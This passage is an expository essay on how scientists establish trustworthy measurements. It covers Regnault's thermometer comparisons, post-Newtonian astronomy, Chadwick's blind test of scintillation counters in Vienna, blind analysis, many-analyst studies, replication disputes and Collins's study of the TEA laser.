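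Pierre-Simon Laplace used caloric to defend a different instrument, the air thermometer. In 1821 he argued that the pressure *P* of a gas is proportional to *ρ*²*c*² and its temperature *T* to *ρc*², where *ρ* is the density of the gas and *c* the free caloric in each molecule. Dividing the first relation by the second makes *P* proportional to *ρT*, so at constant density the pressure of a gas would accurately measure its temperature. This conclusion is nearly true, but physicists later abandoned caloric, and anyone who trusted air thermometers only because of Laplace's argument would then have had no reason to do so.

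### Regnault's test

In 1847, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault published the results of a test that required almost no theory of heat. If a type of thermometer gives the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must at least agree when they are in the same conditions. Regnault called this property comparability. He compared mercury thermometers made from four kinds of glass, using an air thermometer as the reference, and NYU gives these readings in degrees Celsius:

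| Air thermometer | Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Ordinary glass | Green glass | Swedish glass | Largest difference between mercury thermometers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0 |
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 150.30 | 150.15 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 200.80 | 200.50 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 251.85 | 251.44 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | – | – | 4.64 |
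| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | – | – | 6.50 |

The thermometers agree at 100 degrees because that is one of the points used to mark them. At higher temperatures they disagree because the glass expands too, and different kinds of glass expand by different amounts.

In Regnault's air thermometers, the air stayed at a nearly constant volume and he measured its pressure. In simplified form, the reading is

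*t* = 100(*P* − *P*₀) / (*P*₁₀₀ − *P*₀),

where *P*₀ and *P*₁₀₀ are the pressures at the two fixed points. He compared two of these instruments, one of which contained air about a quarter less dense than the other. At about 340 degrees they differed by 0.29 degrees, and at the lower temperatures he tried they differed by less. Air expands about twenty times as much as mercury for the same heating, so the behaviour of the glass matters much less. Regnault concluded that the air thermometer was the only instrument anyone could use with confidence at high temperatures.

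He still used the mercury thermometers he was rejecting to measure the temperature of the thin tubes outside the heated bulb, which contained some of the air. This caused little error, because the tubes held little air and stayed at temperatures where mercury thermometers agree well. If the tubes had 1 per cent of the bulb's volume, an error of one degree in their temperature would change a reading near 340 degrees by only about 0.04 degrees.

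Comparability also relies on the assumption that a real physical property has no more than one value in a given situation, which Chang calls the principle of single value. He thinks neither logic nor experience can prove this. But it is much safer than De Luc's assumption about water. When De Luc's thermometer read 38.6 instead of 40, he could have blamed either the mercury or the water, as in Duhem's argument about failed predictions. If two thermometers in an evenly heated bath differ by 6.5 degrees, at least one of them is wrong, whichever theory of heat is true.

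The test could also have failed to single out one type of thermometer. Every type might have failed, or several might have passed while disagreeing with one another. Regnault found a hint of the second outcome when he compared an air thermometer with one containing a different gas. They differed by almost 3 degrees at about 320, and this comparison alone could not show which gas was at fault.

### Epistemic iteration

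Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they know may be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. Touch gave people a reason to trust thermoscopes, which they then used to correct judgments made by touch. Mercury thermometers helped Regnault build air thermometers, which then showed how inaccurate the mercury ones were.

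Mathematicians can find square roots in a similar way. To find the square root of 2, they start with any positive guess *x* and repeatedly replace it with (*x* + 2/*x*)/2. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. The first guess can be poor because later steps correct it. But a mathematician can check the answer by squaring it, while Regnault had no known true temperature to compare his readings with.

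For this reason, Chang does not present Regnault's work as a final proof. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), he accepts that someone could always have varied something else, and that deciding when the agreement was good enough to build on took trained judgement. Philosophers who want knowledge to rest on beliefs that need no support will find this unsatisfactory. Chang thinks that beliefs support one another, but NYU quotes him saying that this view shows its real potential as a philosophy of progress rather than of justification.

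### Assuming a theory to find what it leaves out

Regnault also used an air thermometer, which relies on the assumption that air obeys a simple gas law, to measure how far real gases depart from that law. The philosopher George Smith says in *Closing the Loop* that such an assumption is a problem only if it introduces an error large enough to spoil the result. He finds a related method in the two centuries of astronomy after Newton.

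Around 1680, Newton knew of seven ways to calculate the orbits of the planets. All were accurate to about 5 minutes of arc, a sixth of the Moon's width, so accuracy alone could not show which was right. Newton's law of gravity offered something more. It implied that a planet would follow a perfect, unmoving ellipse if the Sun's pull were the only force on it. If a planet departed from the ellipse, some other force had to be at work, and astronomers could look for it. Smith describes their procedure as a loop:

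1. Calculate the orbit from all the forces known so far.
2. Subtract the result from the observations and look for a regular pattern in the remainder.
3. Find a physical cause for the pattern, and check that this cause has other effects too.
4. Add the cause to the calculation and start again.

The cause was usually something astronomers already knew. Saturn, for instance, strays from its simple orbit by up to twice the Moon's width over a cycle of nearly 900 years. In 1785 Laplace traced this to the pull of Jupiter, whose effects accumulate because of the shapes and positions of the two orbits.

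A later example concerns the Moon. In 1919, Ernest Brown completed a theory of its motion with more than 1,400 terms derived from gravity, but the Moon still departed from it by up to 15 seconds of arc, in a cycle of roughly 225 years. Either an unknown force was acting on the Moon, or the Earth's rotation, which astronomers used as their clock, was uneven. If the clock is wrong by *δt*, a body moving at an angular speed *n* will seem out of place by *nδt*. The Moon completes an orbit in about 27 days and Mercury in 88, so Mercury should show the same pattern at about a third the size, or 5 seconds of arc. In 1939, Harold Spencer Jones found that it did, and that Venus and the Sun showed corresponding patterns.

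This was good evidence for Brown's theory too, because errors in many of its terms would have hidden the pattern. It also led astronomers, who had timed the orbits by the Earth's rotation, to use the orbits to correct that time from 1950 onward.

On Smith's account, a remainder did not count against Newton's theory unless astronomers failed to find a cause for it that was compatible with the theory. This happened with Mercury. The point of its orbit closest to the Sun moves by about 575 seconds of arc a century, and the pull of the other planets accounts for only about 532. Simon Newcomb considered changing the law of gravity slightly, so that the force weakened as 1/*r*^(2+*ε*) instead of 1/*r*². By a formula of Newton's, a planet in a nearly circular orbit would then turn through

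360° / √(1 − *ε*)

between one closest approach and the next. If *ε* is 0.00000016, this adds about 0.104 seconds of arc per orbit. Mercury makes about 415 orbits a century, which gives the missing 43 seconds. But the same change would shift the Moon's closest point to the Earth by about 140 seconds of arc a century, and by 1903 Brown had shown that the Moon's motion did not allow such a large change. General relativity accounted for the 43 seconds in 1915.

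Astronomers assumed Newton's theory in their calculations, but before relativity they did not need it to measure where the planets were. They corrected those measurements for effects such as the bending of light in the atmosphere, which does not depend on the law of gravity. The measured positions could therefore conflict with the theory.

### Agreement and shared error

Regnault's air thermometers could have agreed with one another and all been wrong. Suppose that whenever the true temperature was *T*, every air thermometer read

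*T* + *T*(100 − *T*)/1000.

If air always expanded unevenly in the same way, air thermometers could all be right at 0 and 100 degrees and all read 52.5 when the true temperature was 50. Regnault would still have found perfect agreement among them. His comparison was good evidence against mercury thermometers, but it could not rule out this shared error in air thermometers. NYU also notes that his tests went up to about 340 degrees, so they supported the air thermometer only in that range.

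A better answer came from the theory of heat engines. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature without reference to any particular substance. If an ideal engine takes in heat *Q*₁ at temperature *T*₁ and gives out heat *Q*₂ at temperature *T*₂, then

*T*₁/*T*₂ = *Q*₁/*Q*₂,

whatever the engine contains. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, experiments by Thomson and James Joule established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with this scale. Joule and Thomson still needed ordinary thermometers for their experiments, so this was another round of iteration. But they also relied on the connection between heat and work, so they could have found errors that Regnault's comparisons would have missed.

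Sometimes people have to rely on agreement between methods before they have such a theory. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. His critics used other methods, such as the expansion of air or the time a hot object took to cool. Chang thinks that each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another. Their agreement was some evidence because the methods were so different, and Wedgwood's temperatures did turn out to be much too high.

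### Who decides what counts as progress

Another objection is that people who use this method set their own standards of success. Regnault wanted his instruments to agree, and Newton's successors wanted smaller discrepancies between predicted and observed motions. An astronomer who believed that planets moved in circles upon circles could also have reduced such discrepancies by adding more circles.

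People who value agreement still cannot choose whether their thermometers agree. Smith's requirement that a cause have effects besides the discrepancy it explains also makes it harder to succeed by adjusting the calculation. Besides accounting for a discrepancy in the motion of Uranus, Neptune was visible through a telescope and had a detectable pull on Saturn, whereas an extra circle in the calculation would have no such effects.

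Newcomb's treatment of Mercury shows what can happen without this requirement. To make his tables accurate, he took the correction that fitted Mercury and applied it to all four inner planets. It gave Venus an extra 17 seconds of arc a century, about twice the figure that general relativity predicts and later measurements support. He had no confirmed cause that would justify extending the correction from Mercury to the other planets.

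Even a clear discrepancy between predictions and observations can result from a mistake. In the second half of the twentieth century, apparent irregularities in the motion of Uranus led some astronomers to search for another planet. In 1993, Myles Standish found that the irregularities disappeared when he used a better value for Neptune's mass, obtained from a spacecraft's visit, and refitted Uranus's calculated orbit to the observations.

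The strongest reply to the objection is that astronomers eventually rejected Newton's theory by the standard they had used to support it. They kept most of what they had discovered with its help, including Neptune and the influence of Jupiter on Saturn. Smith concedes, however, that their evidence came only from bodies in weak and nearly unchanging gravitational fields. Two centuries of success had shown that the theory was very accurate under these conditions, but nobody at the time could have known that they were a special case.

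### What a newcomer can check

Someone who had never heard of caloric or heat engines could still have made useful checks at each stage:

| Stage | What a newcomer can check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | Whether different people put the same objects in the same order | Whether small differences are real |
| Thermoscope | Whether it agrees with touch in clear cases and gives a steady reading in one bath | How large a difference is |
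| Fixed points | Whether a thermoscope returns to the same mark on different days | What the temperatures between the marks are |
| Numerical thermometers | Whether instruments of one type agree away from the points used to mark them | Whether they share an error |
| Thermodynamic scale | Whether thermometers corrected by the theory agree more closely | Whether the theory behind the corrections is right |

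These checks can show that an instrument is bad more easily than that it is good, and they work only if someone varies the factor that causes the error. Regnault compared thermometers made from different kinds of glass. Someone who compared ten mercury thermometers made from the same glass might have found that they agreed almost perfectly at 350 degrees and concluded that mercury was reliable.

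## Keeping expectation and disputed skill from deciding the result

Regnault read his thermometers against a scale, and two people looking at the same column would have written down almost the same number. Many experiments require more judgment from the observer. If a signal is faint, or its analysis involves many choices, people may find what they expect. And if a second laboratory fails to get the result, the first can say that the second lacked the skill.

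### Counting flashes in Vienna

In the 1920s physicists often detected fast charged particles by eye. A particle that hit a screen coated with zinc sulphide produced a tiny flash, and someone sitting in the dark counted the flashes through a microscope. Ernest Rutherford used this method to study what happened when alpha particles, which some radioactive substances emit, struck the nuclei of light elements. He reported in 1919 that they knocked protons out of nitrogen. Hans Pettersson and Gerhard Kirsch, at the Radium Institute in Vienna, then reported protons from elements in which Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge had found none. By April 1927, Kirsch and Pettersson acknowledged in *Über die Atomzertrümmerung durch a-Partikeln* (1927) that the two laboratories' results contradicted each other considerably. Carbon was one of the main points in dispute.

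Both laboratories knew that counting was unreliable. James Chadwick, who worked with Rutherford, had introduced a drill in which people counted for one minute, rested, and stopped after a set amount each day. In Weiner's interview *James Chadwick* (1969), he explained that the drill was partly meant to stop counters imagining flashes. He also recalled that in 1920, before there was a proper drill, Rutherford had announced a light form of helium coming out of oxygen. Chadwick had taken part in some of those experiments and seen no evidence for it.

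Cambridge also tested its counters by having two people watch the same screen. If one reports *N*₁ flashes, the other reports *N*₂, and they agree on *N*₁₂ of them, the estimated number of real flashes is

*N*₁*N*₂ / *N*₁₂.

Suppose there are 100 flashes and each person independently sees 80. They will agree on about 64, and the formula gives the correct answer, 100. If each person also imagines 20 flashes, at different moments from the other, they will report 100 each and still agree on about 64, so the formula gives 156. It corrects for flashes that people miss, but exaggerates the effect of those they imagine.

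Chadwick went to Vienna in December 1927. Hughes (1993), in *The Radioactivists*, describes a tense visit, with one "fierce and very loud discussion". Three young women did the counting for Pettersson's group. In a short trial with carbon, they found a few protons where Chadwick saw none. On 12 December he asked them to count again, but decided the order of the conditions himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they did not know when he had switched to a condition in which no particles could reach the screen. He left the apparatus otherwise as it was, and sent Rutherford these results:

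| Condition | Flashes in each 20-second count | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon exposed, 1.2 mm absorber | 13, 7, 11 | 10.3 |
| Carbon exposed, 8.3 mm absorber | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| Carbon exposed, 14.7 mm absorber | 3, 3, 0, 1, 2 | 1.8 |
| Carbon exposed, 36.3 mm absorber | 1, 5, 1, 0 | 1.75 |
| Carbon exposed, 76.6 mm absorber | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Alpha particles cut off | 1, 0, 3, 3, 0, 6, 2, 3 | 2.25 |

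With the thinnest absorber, scattered alpha particles also reached the screen. The thicker absorbers stopped them, so any remaining flashes should have come from protons. At the next three settings, the women reported 25 flashes in 15 counts, an average of 1.7 per count. When the alpha particles were cut off and there was nothing to see, they reported 18 flashes in 8 counts, a slightly higher average of 2.25.

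The numbers are small. If flashes come at random, the uncertainties are about 0.3 and 0.5, and carbon could still have produced up to about half a flash per count. Chadwick was suitably cautious, telling Rutherford only that the results made it doubtful that many flashes came from carbon. The three zeros are also odd, because if the women were reporting about two false flashes per count whatever the setting, three zeros in a row would happen only about once in 400 tries. They may have had some clue to the setting, or false flashes may have tended to come in runs.

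Hughes points out that Chadwick had imposed Cambridge's way of working on people used to their own. Someone in Vienna could have objected that this upset the counters and spoiled their skill, but the counters reported plenty of flashes with the thinnest absorber, so they could still see flashes. Even if the new routine made them miss protons from carbon, they were reporting flashes that carbon could not have caused. Their earlier results had been consistent, but people who know which setting is in use can produce consistent results whether or not there are any protons.

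Stefan Meyer, the director of the institute, accepted Chadwick's findings and offered to retract the Vienna results publicly. Chadwick declined, and they agreed to let the matter drop. This was kind, but it didn't help anyone else. Physicists in Berlin kept trying to settle the dispute, apparently without knowing about the test, while the Vienna group looked for support from cloud chambers and electrical counters. The historian Maria Rentetzi notes that Pettersson himself later complained of the flash method's "subjective character". After a conference in Cambridge in July 1928, his colleague Ewald Schmidt told Meyer that people there were coming to think that only a method acceptable to all sides could decide the question, though they had not agreed on what that method should be.

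### How blind analysis works

A computer's count of flashes doesn't depend on what anyone hopes to see, but people still decide which data the computer uses and when to stop looking for mistakes. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes how this can bias a result. If a team's measurement disagrees with the accepted value, the team looks for a bug. It will probably find one, and will keep fixing bugs until the disagreement is small enough.

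For example, suppose the accepted value of some quantity is 10 but the true value is 12. The team's software contains one bug that adds 3 and another that subtracts 2, so the first result is 13. The team finds and fixes the bug that adds 3, and gets 10. This matches the accepted value, so they stop searching and publish it. Their correction was sound, but 10 is further from the true value than 13 was.

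It is hard to tell how often this happens. Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, cites measurements of the lifetimes of particles called B mesons that agree very closely. Chance would produce agreement this close only 1.5 per cent of the time. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) discusses four other quantities whose published values stayed close to earlier averages and then jumped. But the jumps came with large improvements in accuracy, which suggests that physicists had changed their technique. Errors in the old technique, rather than experimenters' bias, could explain the earlier agreement.

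Blind analysis prevents the problem by hiding the answer until the analysts have made their choices. In the 1930s, Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass with an apparatus in which the result was proportional to an angle. He asked his machinist to choose an angle of around 340 degrees but not to tell him the exact value. Dunnington measured the angle only after he had finished the rest of the analysis and was ready to publish.

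Physicists can now do the same thing with software. The KTeV experiment used a hidden offset to measure a small difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. A random-number generator chooses a constant, *C*, and a sign, *s*, which is either 1 or −1. Nobody in the analysis sees them.
2. The software calculates the real result, *x*, but shows the analysts only *y* = *sx* + *C*.
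3. The analysts decide which data to keep, make corrections and estimate the uncertainty, while looking only at *y*.
4. Colleagues review the work and ask for changes. When they are satisfied, everyone agrees to accept the result, whatever it is.
5. The team reveals *C* and *s* and calculates *x* = *s*(*y* − *C*). This step is called unblinding.

If *x* is 0.0020, *C* is 0.0050 and *s* is −1, the analysts see 0.0030. If they then exclude some doubtful data and *x* rises to 0.0022, they see *y* fall to 0.0028. They know the size of the change but not whether the real result rose or fell. The offset does not change the statistical uncertainty, so they can still look for the most precise method. KTeV's physicists unblinded their result only a week before they announced it.

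An offset is less suitable for a search, which tests whether a signal exists. Analysts can instead hide the part of the data where a signal would appear. Weber's group could have done this by choosing their thresholds from the time-shifted records, without looking at the number of coincidences at zero delay. Levine could not have produced his six-standard-deviation excess from random numbers this way, because he needed to see the zero-delay count to choose the best thresholds.

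Analysts sometimes need to look at real data to design a search. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) says they must then leave those data out of the final result if they want to call it fully blind. A search for a new particle of unknown mass is harder to blind because nobody knows which part of the data to hide. Roodman thinks such searches may also be the most vulnerable to bias. In difficult cases, he suggests fixing the method on a small part of the data, or mixing in an unknown number of simulated events and removing them at the end.

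The physicist Luis Alvarez helped introduce blind analysis to particle physics after a group claimed to have found free quarks, which physicists otherwise know only as parts of larger particles. The group had made several corrections and chosen which experimental runs to accept. Alvarez suggested a blind analysis, and the group published no further results on free quarks, according to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016). This makes the original claim look doubtful, though it does not show which of the group's choices was at fault.

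### What blinding leaves in place

Blinding keeps people from seeing a result and then changing the analysis to suit their expectations, which is one way theory can affect data. It would have stopped Millikan from leaving out an oil drop because of its calculated charge. He could still have rejected a drop because of a fault in the apparatus, but only before he knew the charge.

Blinding does much less about assumptions built into an experiment before there is a result. Someone who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether mercury expands will get a rising line even if a colleague adds a secret number to every temperature. The researcher who started recording macaques only when the male's heart rate changed would have missed the same females in a blind study. A search for radiation that discards pulses of an unexpected shape will still discard them when the analysis is blinded. Blinding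 may even make such mistakes harder to notice. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* warns that it can hamper the search for systematic errors and prevent people from studying unexpected events in the hidden part of the data.

A blinding method also has to hide the result wherever the analysts might see it. When the BABAR collaboration compared the decays of particles and antiparticles, adding an offset to the final number was not enough, because its physicists could still see the size and direction of the difference in a graph, so they also shifted and flipped the graphs. *Blinding for precision scattering experiments* (2023) adds that a team should choose a method that prevents anyone from accidentally releasing the result before the analysis is complete.

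People may find an obvious mistake after unblinding. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* describes an unwritten rule against changing anything at this stage unless it would seem stupid not to. Its example is a search for dark matter in which every candidate appeared at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month. Most mistakes will be less obvious, and people are likely to find a mistake more obvious when they dislike the result. A team that makes a late correction can reduce this risk by publishing the result both with and without it.

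### When many teams analyse the same data

Even people who do not know the answer have to choose a method. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, investigated how much this choice matters. They scanned the brains of 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles with an equal chance of winning one sum or losing another. They gave the scans to 70 teams and asked each to test the same nine hypotheses, such as whether activity in a particular region increased with the size of the possible gain.

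No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84 per cent of teams reported a significant effect. For three others only about 6 per cent did, and for the remaining five, between 21 and 37 per cent did. If 30 per cent of teams report a significant effect, two teams chosen at random will disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. Someone who read only one team's paper could not have known how much the teams disagreed.

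Many of the teams produced similar maps of brain activity at an earlier stage but then gave different answers about whether a region counted as active. When the organisers combined the maps, they found significant activity in several regions. The disagreement therefore came partly from requiring each team to reduce its map to a yes or no.

Ecologists have found similar variation when analysts estimate the size of an effect instead of answering yes or no. In *Same data, different analysts*, Gould, Fraser, Parker and colleagues (2025) recruited 174 teams to analyse one or both of two datasets. One question was whether blue tit chicks grow less when they have more siblings. On average, the 141 usable estimates showed less growth, but they ranged from a strong effect to none, and a few were significant in the opposite direction. The other question was whether grass cover affects the number of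 eucalyptus seedlings. The average of 85 estimates was close to zero, but about a third were statistically significant in one direction or the other. Reviewers did not rate the analyses furthest from the average clearly worse than the rest, so asking an expert to pick out the bad analyses might not have helped much.

Neither study shows that the teams found what they wanted to find. Two people with no preference about the result can reasonably disagree about how much to smooth a brain image or whether to adjust for the size of a nest. In the brain-imaging study, researchers who bet on the results, including those who had analysed the data themselves, expected a larger number of significant findings than the teams reported. This is some evidence that the teams did not simply confirm their expectations.

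Studying researchers' prior beliefs requires recording them before the analysis. In *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, Borjas and Breznau (2024) used an exercise in which 158 researchers in 71 teams gave their opinions on immigration policy before using the same data to study whether immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. Teams in favour of immigration tended to estimate more positive effects than teams against it, and teams with strong opinions used different statistical models from the rest.

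*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier analysis of the same exercise, found that the researchers' beliefs explained very little of the variation. The two findings are compatible. If half of the teams were on each side, and the averages of the two sides differed by half the standard deviation within each, belief would account for only about 6 per cent of the total variance. But this part is more troublesome than the rest, because averaging the results of more teams from one side would not remove it.

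The researchers' opinions were not randomly assigned, so another factor, such as training, may explain both their opinions and their methods. A better experiment could give some teams a fixed method and others a free choice, and hide the direction of the effect from some teams in each group. If researchers with opposing opinions disagreed only when they could see the direction, they would probably be using the result to choose the method. If they still disagreed when the direction was hidden, their beliefs or training must have led them to different methods beforehand, which blind analysis cannot correct.

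### Does expert advice rescue a failed replication?

These studies hold the data constant, but a replication collects new data, so people can also question how the second team ran the experiment. As Collins argued from the dispute over Weber's bars, these disputes can go on indefinitely if a correct result is the only accepted sign of skill. Psychologists have tested a narrower complaint, that replications fail because the replicators ignore expert advice.

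In 2015, the Reproducibility Project: Psychology reported that fewer than half of its attempts to repeat 100 published studies had succeeded. Some of the original researchers had objected to the plans for repeating their work before anyone collected data. Ebersole, Mathur, Baranski and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, returned to ten of these studies, only one of which had produced a significant effect in the earlier replication. They revised the ten plans and sent them to experts for formal review. Several laboratories then ran both the earlier and revised versions of each study, with a median of about 1,280 participants per study.

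The organisers measured each effect as a correlation, *r*, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| Version | Median effect size, *r* |
|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 |
| First replications, published in 2015 | 0.11 |
| New replications with the earlier plans | 0.04 |
| New replications with the revised plans | 0.05 |

On average, expert review made almost no difference to the effect sizes. In the main comparisons, the revised plans raised *r* by 0.002 or 0.014, depending on the method of analysis. The original effects were much larger than those the replicators found, with or without expert advice.

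Even if a correlation (*r*) of 0.05 is real, it would not vindicate the original experiment. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation, researchers need about 55 people if it is 0.37 and about 3,100 if it is 0.05. If the real effect is that small, a study of ordinary size was very unlikely to detect it, and the original researchers were probably lucky or selective.

*Many Labs 5* weakens the common excuse that a replication failed because the replicators lacked skill. The experts had seen the earlier plans and had a chance to say what was wrong with them, and their corrections did not bring the effects back. This makes the excuse much less convincing, but it does not show that skill never matters, since the project covered only ten studies from one science and reviewers can correct only what they know how to write down. Tacit knowledge might still separate the original laboratory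 from the others. Anyone who now blames a lack of skill in these cases should be able to say what the skill consists of, or at least demonstrate it by getting the result again where others can watch.

### What a dispute about skill can teach

The philosopher Uljana Feest thinks arguments over failed replications can be useful. In *The experimenters' regress reconsidered* (2016), she discusses the "Mozart effect". In 1993, Frances Rauscher and colleagues reported that students did better on spatial reasoning tests after listening to a Mozart piano sonata for ten minutes. Many of the other psychologists who tried to repeat this result failed.

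The argument that followed was partly about competence and partly about what the effect was supposed to be. It could depend on Mozart, on any complex music, or on anything that puts people in a good mood. It could apply to all spatial reasoning or only to certain tasks. Psychologists needed a view on these questions before they could judge whether a replication had used the right music and test. Feest argues that scientists are often right to doubt one another's results because nobody yet knows which conditions matter, and that these doubts lead them to find out. In 2001, for instance, William Thompson, Glenn Schellenberg and Gabriela Husain found that the advantage disappeared when they accounted for differences in how alert and cheerful the music made people. If they were right, the original experimenters had produced a real difference but misunderstood it.

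In *Why Replication Is Overrated* (2019), Feest adds that every replication requires a judgement about which features of the original experiment must stay the same. A psychologist repeating the Mozart experiment will not look for the same chairs but may wonder whether to use the same recording. The decision depends on a theory, perhaps unstated, about what caused the effect. Blind analysis cannot remove this form of theory-ladenness, because researchers make the decision before there are any data to hide.

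Others worry that such arguments mainly protect weak claims. Daniel Simons argues in *The Value of Direct Replication* (2014) that any competent researcher should be able to obtain a reliable effect by using the same procedure with enough participants. Two experiments always differ in some way, so a defender of the claim can always blame a failed replication on some difference. Someone who treats every success as support and every failure as incompetence will grow more confident in a claim whether or not it is true.

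Rauscher and Gordon Shaw suggested in 1998 that some replications of the Mozart effect had failed because an earlier spatial test interfered with it, and that putting a different task in between would restore it. This was a good suggestion because it was specific enough for others to test. Kenneth Steele and colleagues tried it and did not recover the effect. After that, it would have been less reasonable to accept another explanation of the same type without first seeing evidence for it.

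Feest is right that a failed replication can show people that they have misunderstood a phenomenon. But this requires someone to name the condition that made the difference and then vary it, preferably in a single laboratory, where the result should appear with the condition and disappear without it. Until then, the defender should accept a narrower claim. If an effect appears only with one recording, one test and one group of students, it may be real, but it is no longer the effect that first interested people.

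### What to agree on before a replication starts

It is easier to reach agreement when nobody knows who will benefit from it. The people who made the claim and the people who doubt it should settle the following points in writing before they collect any data:

- **The claim and its regime.** They should state how large the effect should be and under which conditions it should appear. The original team should name any condition that it considers essential, since it will be hard to believe in one that it mentions only after a failure.
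- **A test of skill that does not depend on the disputed result.** In Vienna, the counters could show that they saw flashes when scattered alpha particles reached the screen. A psychology laboratory might have to reproduce a well-established effect of similar size. If a team passes, the other side should not later call it incompetent without new evidence.
- **A condition in which the effect cannot occur.** Somebody who is not taking the readings should decide when to use it and keep the order secret. There should be enough readings to show a difference of the size that matters, which Chadwick's eight counts could only just do.
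- **The analysis.** They should decide which data to exclude, what to hide, who will keep the hidden values and what would justify a change after unblinding. If several teams will analyse the data, they should also decide how to combine the answers, so that nobody can choose a favourite afterwards.
- **The meaning of each result.** They should say what would count as a success, a failure or an inconclusive result, and collect enough data to make the last one unlikely.
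- **Publication.** They should promise to publish the result in every case. Chadwick and Meyer's silence spared Pettersson some embarrassment, but it left other physicists working on a dispute without the best evidence about it.

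## Choosing an outcome that both sides can read

Two sides can agree in advance on what counts as success much more easily if both can recognise it when it happens. While Collins was following the dispute over Weber's bars, he was also studying physicists who were building a new kind of laser. The apparatus was very hard to build, but they had no trouble agreeing on what counted as success.

### A laser that could burn the wall

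The TEA laser (transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser) produces a powerful infrared beam from gas at ordinary pressure. Physicists had struggled to do this because an electric discharge through gas at that pressure usually forms an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem in 1968 by using very short pulses and sending the discharge across the laser rather than along it. The laboratory kept the device secret until 1970.

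For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed physicists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, and at the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had made one work from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with the necessary experience, or had taken on someone who had worked there. Another British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a successful laser, could not make it work, and gave up.

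One obstacle was the length of a wire. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally leave the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from the capacitor to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance (its tendency to oppose changes in current) would stop the laser from working. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and could have copied the frame without knowing why it mattered.

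The laser therefore required tacit knowledge, as Weber's bars did, but anyone could tell when it was working because the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. In 1972 Collins visited laboratories of both kinds. As he drove across Nevada at the end of the trip, he realised that he could not study gravitational-wave detectors the way he studied lasers, because he could not tell which detectors worked. He thought his project had failed, but about 20 minutes later he realised that the physicists had the same problem.

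In a 1985 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Collins wrote that "the circle was readily broken" for the laser. His first reason was that nobody doubted that the laser ought to work, and his second was that nobody doubted whether a particular one was working. The second seems more important, because the first did not apply to the inventors. Other people had assured them that the principle could not possibly work, and a working laser was enough to refute this. If the inventors had failed, however, nobody could have told whether the principle was wrong or they lacked the skill. An obvious outcome can settle the matter when an experiment succeeds, but a failure may leave the circle unbroken.

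Franklin uses the laser case to argue against Collins. The physicist Harrison had great difficulty building two such lasers, despite his experience with them and his excellent contacts. He eventually found and corrected errors in his apparatus, and the lasers then worked. Franklin concludes that Harrison's troubles cast no doubt on experimental evidence, because Harrison could clearly demonstrate his success.

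Franklin is right that an experiment can be hard to repeat even when there is no regress, but Collins can accept this and still use the laser as a contrast. In *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, Pinch sees a tension between Collins's realism about skill and his constructivism about the regress. The tension is less serious if the regress arises only where people lack an outcome they can all recognise.

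### Five conditions

An outcome check judges a claim by whether what it promises happens, without judging the reasoning behind it. The laser, Weber's bars and the flash-counting in Vienna suggest five conditions that such a check should meet to escape the circle:

1. Both sides define success beforehand, in terms they both accept. "The beam chars a board three metres away" would do for the laser, whatever people think about how it works.
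2. They trust the read-out for reasons that do not depend on the claim. People could recognise smoke before anyone had built a laser, but Weber and his critics disagreed about how to recognise a pulse.
3. Success would be unlikely if the claim were false. Walls do not start smoking by themselves, whereas Weber's bars produced coincidences by chance every day.
4. There is a control, in which the experimenters remove the supposed cause and keep everything else the same. Chadwick did this when he cut off the alpha particles and the counters went on reporting flashes.
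5. The quantity they measure is the one that matters, or they have good evidence that the two go together. Someone who measured only the current through the gas could be satisfied with a laser that produced no beam.

If a check meets these conditions, the judge does not need to understand how the device works. The people who built the TEA laser often did not understand how it worked either.

### A recipe can work for the wrong reason

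The recipe is the set of steps that produces a result, and the explanation is the reason those steps work. One developer told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the lasers worked. His team had added a row of wires to make the electric field less even. The wires improved the discharge, but not for the reason the team had expected.

Another laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that even small errors would matter. One group found the electrodes impossibly difficult to make. But a second group filed them roughly to shape from templates and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both had complete success.

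A successful outcome is therefore better evidence for the recipe than for the explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new remedy has a 0.3 probability of working for reason A, a 0.3 probability of working for reason B, and a 0.4 probability of not working at all. A patient will recover with a probability of 0.9 if the remedy works for either reason, and 0.1 if it does not work.

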